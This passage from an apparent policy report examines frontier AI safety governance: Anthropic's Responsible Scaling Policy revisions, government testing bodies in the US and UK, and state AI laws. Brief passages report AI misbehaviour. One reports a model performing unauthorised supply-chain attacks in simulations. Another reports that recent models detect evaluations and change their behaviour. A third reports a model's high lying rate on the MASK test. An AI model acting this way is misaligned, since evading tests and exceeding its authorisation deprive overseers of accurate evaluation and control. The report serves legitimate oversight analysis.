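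In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), explains how he thinks the race to the top works. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, the hiring benefits of a safety policy can make up for its burdens. But he has a stake in the claim and gives no figures. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may name a practice merely to show that they would fit in. His larger objection is that Anthropic has to stay near the front to influence its rivals, which also speeds up the race to build more powerful AI.

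The history of Responsible Care is a reason not to count adoption of a framework as success. Several AI developers have stretched or ignored their own frameworks. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes cases that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, has documented.

- In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cyber capability. Its framework appeared to require safeguards at that rating against misalignment, which is when a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that the rule covered only models that could also work on their own for long periods. It admitted that it had no robust way to test for that ability.
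- In the same month Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini models. The new version scored 84.6% on a test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework promised new evaluations after a material increase in performance, but the company first pointed to its evaluation of the older model. It later said that it had run more tests.
- In August 2025 xAI announced that it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. One week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to coding.

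Only the first two of the three cases are open to dispute. No outside body had the power to settle the question in any of them before the model went on sale. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) has admitted to smaller lapses in the RSP's first year, such as finishing one round of tests three days late and leaving out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six.

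### Why consensus did not follow

Anthropic's third hope was that crossing a threshold would work as an alarm. It found instead that models spent a long time in what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing those tests does not prove that an amateur could make a weapon in a real laboratory. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

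Governments that doubted that CFCs damaged the ozone layer could look at measurements of a hole over Antarctica, but Anthropic had no comparable evidence to show them. It adopted the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution because it could not rule out the risks they address, and it acknowledges that this uncertainty made a weak case for asking anyone else to do the same.

The fourth hope had also failed as of early 2026. Anthropic wrote that safety had yet to gain much support in the US federal government, which had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth. It also cited a study by the research organisation RAND that found no company could yet secure a model against the most capable states, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

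### Version 3.0 and its successors

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the RSP with a version that no longer implied a promise to pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace if a careful developer paused while others carried on. Anthropic therefore separated the commitments it would keep whatever its rivals did from its recommendations for the whole industry. The table summarises three of the thresholds in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

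| If AI models can... | Anthropic plans to... | It recommends that every frontier developer... |
|---|---|---|
| help people with basic scientific training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | keep its ASL-3 protections or better | make a strong argument that its models do not make individuals or small teams much more dangerous |
| replace the rare experts needed to develop new types | apply protections at least as strong to more uses, and advise policymakers | make the same argument for well-funded teams, probably with much better security |
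| automate AI research or dramatically speed it up | log and monitor all critical development work, study its models' behaviour, and pursue ambitious security research | show that even states and malicious insiders could not misuse or steal its models, and that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe themselves |

Anthropic also began publishing two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public, nonbinding goals, and Anthropic grades its own progress toward them. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the danger from Anthropic's models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why the company is going ahead.

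Karnofsky expected modest goals to work better than the old threats, comparing them to a runner's goal of a personal best instead of a world record. Some early evidence supports him. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an automated system that would find more serious jailbreaks than all the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company was only moderately confident of success, but by its own assessment it met the goal in October, almost three months early.

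Four smaller revisions followed between April and July. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic could still choose to pause. Version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, tightened the definition of accelerated AI research and reduced the number of employees who must see the complete Risk Reports. These revisions slightly increased outside scrutiny but did not restore the pause.

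### Competitor clauses

Every version of the RSP made some allowance for less careful rivals. Under the first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless developer were about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version's allowance was much broader. If a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic could lower its own, provided it admitted the danger and pressed the US government to act.

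Other developers have similar clauses. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it must first confirm that the risks have changed and announce the adjustment. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 recommends some safeguards for the industry as a whole, and whether the company adopts them depends partly on what other developers do. Anthropic's version 3.0 therefore departed less from industry practice than the reaction to it might suggest.

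Version 3.0 turned the clause around. As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals did not keep up. Now it starts from weaker ones and promises to strengthen them in three situations:

- If it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no rival will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it stops believing that it has a significant lead.
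- If there is strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk, it will match them, and delay until it can.
- If one rival adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay.

The second promise resembles the attitude of Rawls's citizens, who will do their part if others do theirs. But it takes effect only when Anthropic has strong evidence about all the relevant rivals. If even one of them is secretive, Anthropic can keep the promise without having to match the others. The old clauses had the opposite weakness, since one reckless company could release everyone else from their promises. Both kinds of clause depend on someone who can see inside several developers and report what they are doing.

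### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Karnofsky denies that the RSP ever irrevocably bound Anthropic, since it always allowed revisions. He accepts that many people thought it did and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. His main argument is that nobody knew enough in 2023 to write good binding commitments about 2026, and that bad ones waste effort and distort judgement. He also doubts that a unilateral pause would inspire others to follow, and thinks some companies close to the frontier would treat it as an opportunity. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make such commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

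The critics mostly agree that the old policy was unworkable, but they object that people relied on it. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes Oliver Habryka, a prominent figure in the AI safety community, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company. After a critic said publicly that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the critic evidently had not read it. Habryka believes the policy's reputation as binding made it more acceptable for safety-minded people to work at a company that was racing to build powerful AI. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was right to announce the change early but should still face consequences for breaking its word. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for two decades, said he had never trusted the RSP.

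Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's decision to drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks, but came to see it more favourably. They prefer it to keeping the promise and falling behind, or keeping it on paper and using the escape clause when the time came. They still fear other companies will copy the retreat without the added transparency. They also point out that if the real problem is collective action, Anthropic ought to be lobbying harder for regulation.

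Karnofsky has a reasonable case about the wording, because the escape clause was in the text. But a policy can reassure rivals and the public only if they know what it commits the company to, and even senior employees seem to have misjudged that. Other companies had copied the RSP's format, and no frontier developer had paused because of such a policy. Gallagher recalls that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in 2024 that companies would discard these policies once they became inconvenient. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause before it had to honour it, which is some evidence that the prediction was right.

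The argument became public again on 18 November 2026, when Anthropic was about to list its shares. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that the statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the dropped commitment to pause. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, along with people who want AI to advance faster. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Dropping the commitment therefore did some damage to Anthropic's reputation, but the damage came nine months later and did not stop the share sale.

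### The first big threshold under the new policy

Anthropic's threshold for accelerated AI research requires the pace of progress to double, for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. Two years of ordinary progress would then happen in one. If ordinary progress multiplies effective computing power by 9 in a year, the doubled pace would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9).

In August 2026 Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR reviewed an unredacted version of the report. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that July's models might plausibly have crossed the threshold, but agreed that their risk of causing a catastrophe was low. On 10 November Anthropic told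 investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

This episode supports Karnofsky's prediction that a company would find it easier to be candid once candour no longer triggered a pause. Anthropic declared the threshold met based on a forecast, when it could still have called the evidence ambiguous. The critics can reply that the declaration was easy because the new policy calls only for monitoring, research and reports, whereas the old one would have raised the question of a pause. Anthropic had a separate reason to be candid, since misleading investors in a share offering is illegal.

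The outside review also had limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help rivals speed up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

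Since then Anthropic has accepted some delay without a binding promise. On 30 November, following up his September call for a slower pace, Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of training for its next base model from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to build the next one. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one. The post still accepts that something was delayed, because the company had already told investors about a delay of more than a month. Securities law therefore provided more assurance about the delay than the RSP did.

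### Employees as defenders of the rules

A developer's own staff are the nearest thing to a constituency that company safety frameworks have created. Some joined because of the framework, and some have jobs that depend on it. They are also best placed to see whether the developer is following it, and they can leave, which matters because developers compete fiercely for talent.

Anthropic's policy lets employees report violations anonymously, and to someone other than the officer who runs the policy. The company also promises not to retaliate against them or use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to the complete Risk Reports. Now Anthropic must show the complete reports to at least 200 people and can give the rest a version with minor redactions. It cites its growth and the sensitivity of some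 information, but the change means fewer people can notice if a public report is misleading.

Staff also have a financial reason to let the rules lapse. Many own shares that a long pause would make less valuable, and Habryka says that the senior employees who defended the RSP are now worth at least tens of millions of dollars each. Karnofsky, who favoured dropping the commitment to pause, says that staff discussed at length whether the new goals would be as effective. At least one well-known researcher at Anthropic, Sam Bowman, publicly endorsed the change.

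Concern appears to have grown since. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model internal would not make it safe. These reports show that employees are worried, but they do not yet show that employees can change a company's decisions.

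OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers suggests how exposed such employees may be. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press gives both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests ahead of safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he had been told the problem was how he communicated with it. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

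Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts who is right. A developer needs to protect secrets, and an employee who leaked a valuable research method would deserve to lose their job. But safety researchers cannot help an outside evaluator without discussing sensitive matters. If the employer alone decides which conversations are permitted, cautious employees will probably say less than the rules allow, whatever OpenAI's motives were.

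### The four questions

1. Who gained a reason to defend the rules? Safety staff did, because the frameworks gave them authority over product decisions and sometimes their jobs. Outside evaluators such as METR gained work and access. Neither group can overrule a chief executive, and many of the staff also gain when the company moves faster.

2. Did that reason come from the institution or from outside it? For ASL-3 it came largely from the RSP, through a public target, an official responsible for meeting it and a report that made retreat embarrassing. The spread to other companies owed something to Anthropic's example and something to governments. Once laws required frameworks, companies had an outside reason to keep one, though not necessarily a demanding one. Gallagher notes that Anthropic met California's requirement with a separate, thinner document that attached no binding safeguards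 to its risk levels.

3. Did the support hold when compliance became costly? It held at moderate cost, since Anthropic has kept its ASL-3 safeguards. It failed for the pause, which Anthropic gave up when the higher safeguards began to look unachievable. The delays that Anthropic has accepted since then depend on its leaders' judgement, and they could end as soon as that judgement changes.

4. Who had no stake? Developers that expected to gain from a rival's pause had no reason to want strong frameworks, and the weakest framework cost its owner little. The public had the largest stake in the thresholds and no part in setting them. People who bought shares in the November 2026 offering did so after Anthropic had dropped the promise to pause, so they never had to decide whether they would put up with it.

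## Government testing bodies in the United States and the United Kingdom

Anthropic's newer promises depend on what its rivals are doing, so checking them requires information from inside several developers at once. Since 2023 the American and British governments have each had a team that might do this. Both teams test frontier models, often before release, but they rely on developers to provide the models voluntarily and cannot stop a product from going on sale. The American team became useful enough to developers that some lobbied for it, but in 2026 their support did little to protect its independence.

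### The American centre and its three names

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. The institute's first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

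In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security" (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*). NIST (2025) said the centre would now be industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research. The testing changed very little. By October 2026 the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump had started calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence".

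The centre therefore survived the change to an administration that disliked its original purpose, which is an achievement for a small agency with no permanent legal standing. But it survived partly by presenting itself as a service to industry, and this affected who supported it.

### What developers get from the agreements

The centre tests whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced new agreements in May 2026. The version on sale may refuse a question about a virus, but testers can't learn from that refusal how much relevant information the model contains or what someone could get from it by bypassing the safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take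 part, and the agreements allow testing on classified systems.

Developers get help they could not easily buy. A company may be unable to tell whether its model's answer about a nerve agent is dangerously accurate, because many of the people who know work for governments and can't discuss it. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a policy blueprint, lists classified intelligence, secure computing and weapons expertise among the things no private company can replicate. The agreements also give a developer one office to deal with and feedback it can use to improve a product. After an accident, the developer could point out that the government had tested its model, much as chemical companies could cite their membership of Responsible Care.

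The developer gives up little for these benefits. It has to support the tests and trust the government with a valuable model, but it still decides when to release the model.

On 5 May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements too. OpenAI and Anthropic had already renegotiated theirs to fit the new administration's priorities. Tom's Hardware concluded that all five major American developers were now taking part. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models.

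This was a large increase in coverage, though the numbers can make it look more complete than it was. Meta, which later signed the White House's safety accord, was not one of the five. A single model may go through several evaluations, so the 40 evaluations may have covered fewer than 40 models, and outsiders could not work out what share of new releases the centre had tested.

It is also unclear how much the centre's own work contributed to its growth. The day before the announcement, news outlets reported that the administration was considering compulsory reviews because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. The three companies must have begun negotiating before those reports, but they may well have seen a voluntary agreement as a way to avoid stricter requirements.

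### The order to stop publishing

The centre's leadership was already unsettled. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to run it. The White House forced him out after four days, reportedly because of his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Chris Fall replaced him and resigned in July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then also became the centre's acting head.

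Meanwhile the White House was arguing about who should test AI models. Trump had planned to sign a broad executive order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". The postponement reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. On 2 June he signed a much narrower version in private. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* contrasts the private signing with the ceremony that usually accompanies his AI announcements.

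The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told several agencies to design a voluntary testing framework within 60 days. Under the framework, a developer could ask the government whether a new model was a "covered frontier model". If it was, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, would decide which models were covered, using classified tests of their cyber abilities. The agencies in charge had to consult the Commerce Department but did not have to give CAISI any role. The order also states that it does not authorise compulsory licences or approval before release.

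Within about a week, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the agencies carried out the order. The White House also told CAISI to take down its announcement of the May agreements. These details come from Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story that relies on unnamed sources. CAISI kept testing models internally. Some officials were annoyed with Cairncross because they thought the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing.

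There is a reasonable argument for some secrecy, since a report explaining how a model broke into a network could help criminals, and classified tests may draw on facts about weapons that nobody should publish. These risks justify withholding technical details, but they are a weaker reason for withholding every result.

The halt also lasted longer than its original explanation suggested. An official said in August that the administration had finalised the framework (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), but a month later the White House had still not released it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Members of Congress began asking in August why the centre's reports had stopped, but it had still not resumed publishing by November.

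### Why its defenders could not protect it

OpenAI and other companies had told administration officials that CAISI was important and should keep its power. OpenAI also argued this publicly in a blueprint dated the same day as the executive order. It asked Congress to make the centre permanent and fund it properly, and wanted the centre's director to report to a member of the Cabinet. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) noted that OpenAI wanted civilian scientists in charge of testing, whereas the White House had chosen the NSA in its order. OpenAI repeated its request for permanent authorisation and funding in *Building A Stronger AI Safety Authority*.

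The centre had been useful to the companies it tested, and at least one of them worked to defend it. It now had a constituency that did not exist in 2023, as the theory of policy feedback would predict.

The constituency had little leverage, though. Developers could most obviously threaten to stop handing over models, but that would have damaged the centre even more than the White House had. They also wanted other things from the administration, so they had good reason to avoid a public fight over a small agency's reports. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* describes CAISI as having been "strengthened under President Trump", which overstates how well the centre fared that year.

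Developers also needed the published reports less than others did, because a developer can learn its own results privately. The reports mattered more to outside researchers, customers comparing products, and rival developers that wanted to know whether everyone was being careful. None of these groups had an agreement with the centre or an obvious way to defend it. The halt also made it harder for them to become defenders later, as the hospitals and banks did in the three-company example, because they could not come to depend on reports that stayed inside the government.

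### Support for testing without support for delay

A developer may sincerely want a government testing body to exist and still oppose any finding that would delay its product. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an access agreement gives a developer help worth $20 million a year and costs it $5 million. The developer gains $15 million a year, so it will argue for the tester's budget. Now suppose the tester can hold back a release, which would cost the developer $100 million. If there is a 10% chance of this each year, the expected loss is $10 million and the developer still gains $5 million. If the chance is 20%, the developer expects to lose $5 million a year and would rather have no agreement.

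The American centre has only ever had the kind of power described in the first case, so developers' support for it is weak evidence of what they would do in the others. Three proposals from June 2026 differ widely on delay.

| Proposal | Would testing be compulsory? | Could the government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| The executive order | No | No |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Yes, for the most capable models, once CAISI was ready | No |
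| Anthropic's framework | Yes | Yes, and it could reverse one |

OpenAI's version goes further than the order. It would require developers to publish the findings and explain how they had responded. It would also require federal agencies to avoid frontier systems that had not gone through a recognised safety evaluation, so a developer that refused testing would lose government customers. In the example, if those customers were worth $10 million a year, the developer would tolerate a 25% chance of delay before wanting to leave, instead of 15%.

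But OpenAI would also let a developer release its model without penalty if CAISI missed a legal deadline, even if it did so for lack of staff or computers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI a Markup*, a critique from an independent think tank, points out that the requirement would then bind only as far as CAISI had the capacity to keep up. A government could therefore weaken the rule without repealing it, by underfunding the centre. To its credit, OpenAI has asked for more funding for CAISI, but under its plan the rule's strength would still depend on each year's budget.

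Without a deadline, an overworked agency could delay a harmless product for months, and developers would have less reason to support the agency. A compromise might let the agency extend the deadline only when early tests found some evidence of danger.

Anthropic's proposal, published eight days after OpenAI's, is modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's approval of aircraft. It shows that a developer can, at least publicly, support a power to block releases. That support is easier to understand if the power would apply to every developer, because a company loses fewer customers to rivals that must pass the same tests. But this is still only a proposal, and Anthropic has never had to accept a government order to hold back a model under such a law. Its own promise to pause did not last once keeping it looked likely to hurt its business.

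Sacks and other advisers worried about delay for a different reason. They warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of new models and hinder innovation, and in their view even a centre friendly to industry could cause such delays. Delay does real harm, especially if the model would have helped companies defend their networks. This is a reason to test quickly and set high thresholds, but not to hide the results of tests already done.

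### Moving closer to the White House

In October CNA relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Another official said Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the centre six months earlier, so the plan may have been less hostile to the department than it appeared.

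In November, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, the centre had $10 million a year and no permanent director. Two former government officials said that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees would alter or mute findings that the technology industry disliked.

Other people told AP that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence, and perhaps more money. They may be right. At Peach Bottom, INPO's warnings achieved little until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant. CAISSI has no power over developers either, so its findings matter only if someone powerful acts on them. Whether a report reaches the president's chief of staff may matter more than how good it is.

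The same few people would then decide both whether to act on a finding and whether anybody else could see it. Trump had repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The officials closest to him had also publicly committed to keeping America ahead. A finding that a leading American model was unsafe would embarrass them as well as its developer. Publication is a partial safeguard because it lets Congress and outside experts notice if the White House ignores a serious result. The centre's closeness to the White House would therefore have been much less worrying if it had kept the right to publish. It had lost that right by November, and the extra money had not arrived.

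The administration was also making the centre less necessary. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports that signatories of the September accord do not have to publish their audit results. Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul* reports that they agreed at a later meeting to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were also planning their own standards body. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked AP what role government testing would have once companies were setting up internal evaluations and hiring their own evaluators. One answer is that a company can limit a private evaluator's access or stop using it. The company can also refuse a voluntary government test, but it cannot replace the government with a more lenient tester.

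### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) does similar work with far more money. AP puts the American centre's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's, which implies roughly $80 million a year for AISI. Like CAISI, AISI is part of a government department and began in 2023 as an AI Safety Institute. Its larger budget did not prevent ministers from redirecting it. In February 2025 the government renamed it and narrowed its focus to security and crime, including weapons and cyberattacks, dropping bias and freedom of speech.

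Unlike CAISI, AISI kept publishing in 2026, but its legal position is no stronger. Developers give it models voluntarily. Ministers planned a bill to give the institute a statutory basis and make developers' voluntary commitments binding, but it had not become law by December 2026. In principle, a British minister could do to AISI much of what the White House did to CAISI.

AISI's best-known results concern hacking. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Each AI model started on a computer connected to the network, without a password for it, and had to take control of the part holding the company's research. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded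 in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every attempt it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The network had automatic protection but no people or AI systems responding to the attack, and a mistake in its router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The results therefore don't show that a member of the public could use either model to break into a well-defended company.

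The costs help explain why budgets matter so much. Twelve runs at $168 each would cost only about $2,000. The expensive part was the months of skilled work it took to design a hard enough test, and the models beat it almost at once. AISI presumably now needs a harder one. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year including overheads, CAISI's entire $10 million would pay for 40 people, with nothing left for computers. INPO had about ten times that many staff by 2011, and the reactors it inspected changed much more slowly than AI models do.

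The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises British organisations on defending their networks, is an important user of AISI's reports and helped to review the design of Zero Energy. When the results came out in December, the NCSC used them to urge organisations to reassess their risks and to fix weaknesses within hours instead of days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. If AISI closed, the NCSC would lose a source of evidence that it helped to create. In Washington, the security officials were the centre's rivals. The June order let the NSA decide which models to cover, and Cairncross's allies wanted more say over evaluation. A security agency can be a civilian testing body's strongest defender or the strongest competitor for its job, probably depending a good deal on whether the two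 worked together before the subject became important.

Developers can use AISI's results too. OpenAI had given both Astra models its own "Critical" rating for cyber risk, and AISI said the December results supported that rating. This made OpenAI's judgement more credible. But because AISI agreed with the company, the report did little to test whether OpenAI would tolerate unwelcome findings.

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release and found that, in simulations, the model carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. It published this finding in September in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). OpenAI evidently kept cooperating, since AISI was also able to test GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards disabled. Developers can therefore tolerate a public tester that sometimes embarrasses them, which is evidence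 against the idea that voluntary access always requires silence.

Bad publicity still harms a company less than delaying a release. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI, including the British institute, AISI. Rost divides accountability into three parts: someone can observe what a company does, make it explain itself, and impose consequences if the explanation is poor. Rost gives a strong rating to the US Food and Drug Administration, which can recall an AI medical device or withdraw its authorisation. AISI can observe and publish, but others decide whether there are any consequences. In the worked model's terms, AISI raises the chance of detection, *p*, while the sanction, *F*, consists mostly of bad publicity. Even *p* may not keep rising, because recent models, as Rost notes, can detect when they are being tested and change their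 behaviour.

The British institute has a better chance of building lasting support than its American counterpart because its reports can reach people who have their own reasons to want more of them, such as network defenders and companies choosing a supplier. The comparison cannot show that publication or funding explains this advantage, since Britain also has a different government and fewer leading AI companies that might object to the institute's work. It also cannot show what would happen if the institute found something alarming a week before a major launch and asked the developer to wait.

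### The four questions

1. Who gained a reason to defend the rules? Developers did, because they received expert help and a single contact in government. In Britain the NCSC gained evidence that it uses in its own work. Both groups have more reason to defend the testing bodies than to defend a power to stop releases, which neither body has.

2. Did that reason come from the institution or from outside it? The expertise and the working relationships came from the testing bodies. Much of the urgency in 2026 came from outside, through models that could hack and the possibility of compulsory reviews. In the United States that urgency strengthened the case for testing while weakening the civilian body that did it.

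3. Did the support hold when compliance became costly? OpenAI kept working with AISI after an unflattering report, so its support held at a small cost. Developers continued to speak up for the American centre but did not save its publications or its independence. Nobody knows whether they would support either body if a finding held up an important release.

4. Who had no stake? American customers and researchers lost the published assessments without having had any say in the decision. People worried about bias or privacy had little reason to defend bodies that concentrate on national security. Foreign developers, including the Chinese companies that make the best open-weight models, had no part in the five American agreements, and an American company that found testing too burdensome could stop volunteering.

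## Frontier AI laws in American states, the European Union and Australia

The American and British testing bodies depend on developers' goodwill, but a legislature can compel developers to comply. Since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and keep to it. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, the European Union has its own rules for general-purpose models, and Australia announced a plan for binding rules in November 2026. Such laws still need defenders, because opponents have tried to override, delay and weaken them.

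### From company policies to legal duties

California's legislature first passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, and would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He then convened a group of experts, who recommended in June 2025 that the state "trust but verify". Companies would design and disclose their own safety practices, and the state would check their claims. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for the final vote, describes the bill that followed as narrower and focused on transparency. The bill's sponsors argued that it required very little beyond what companies already did voluntarily. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

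All three state laws cover developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, which would take ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, almost four months. Developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, report serious incidents, and regularly tell the state about risks from models they use internally.

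The table compares the laws, mainly using two guides by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* and *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended in 2026 | July 2026 |
| Main duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 for registration, January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
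| Time allowed to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Developers pay for the overseeing office | No | Yes | Yes |

New York's law started out tougher. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it, she complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" and announced that the legislature had agreed to change it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments cut the largest fines by 90%. An audit requirement had also been dropped during months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced, according to NYU Stern Center for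 Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

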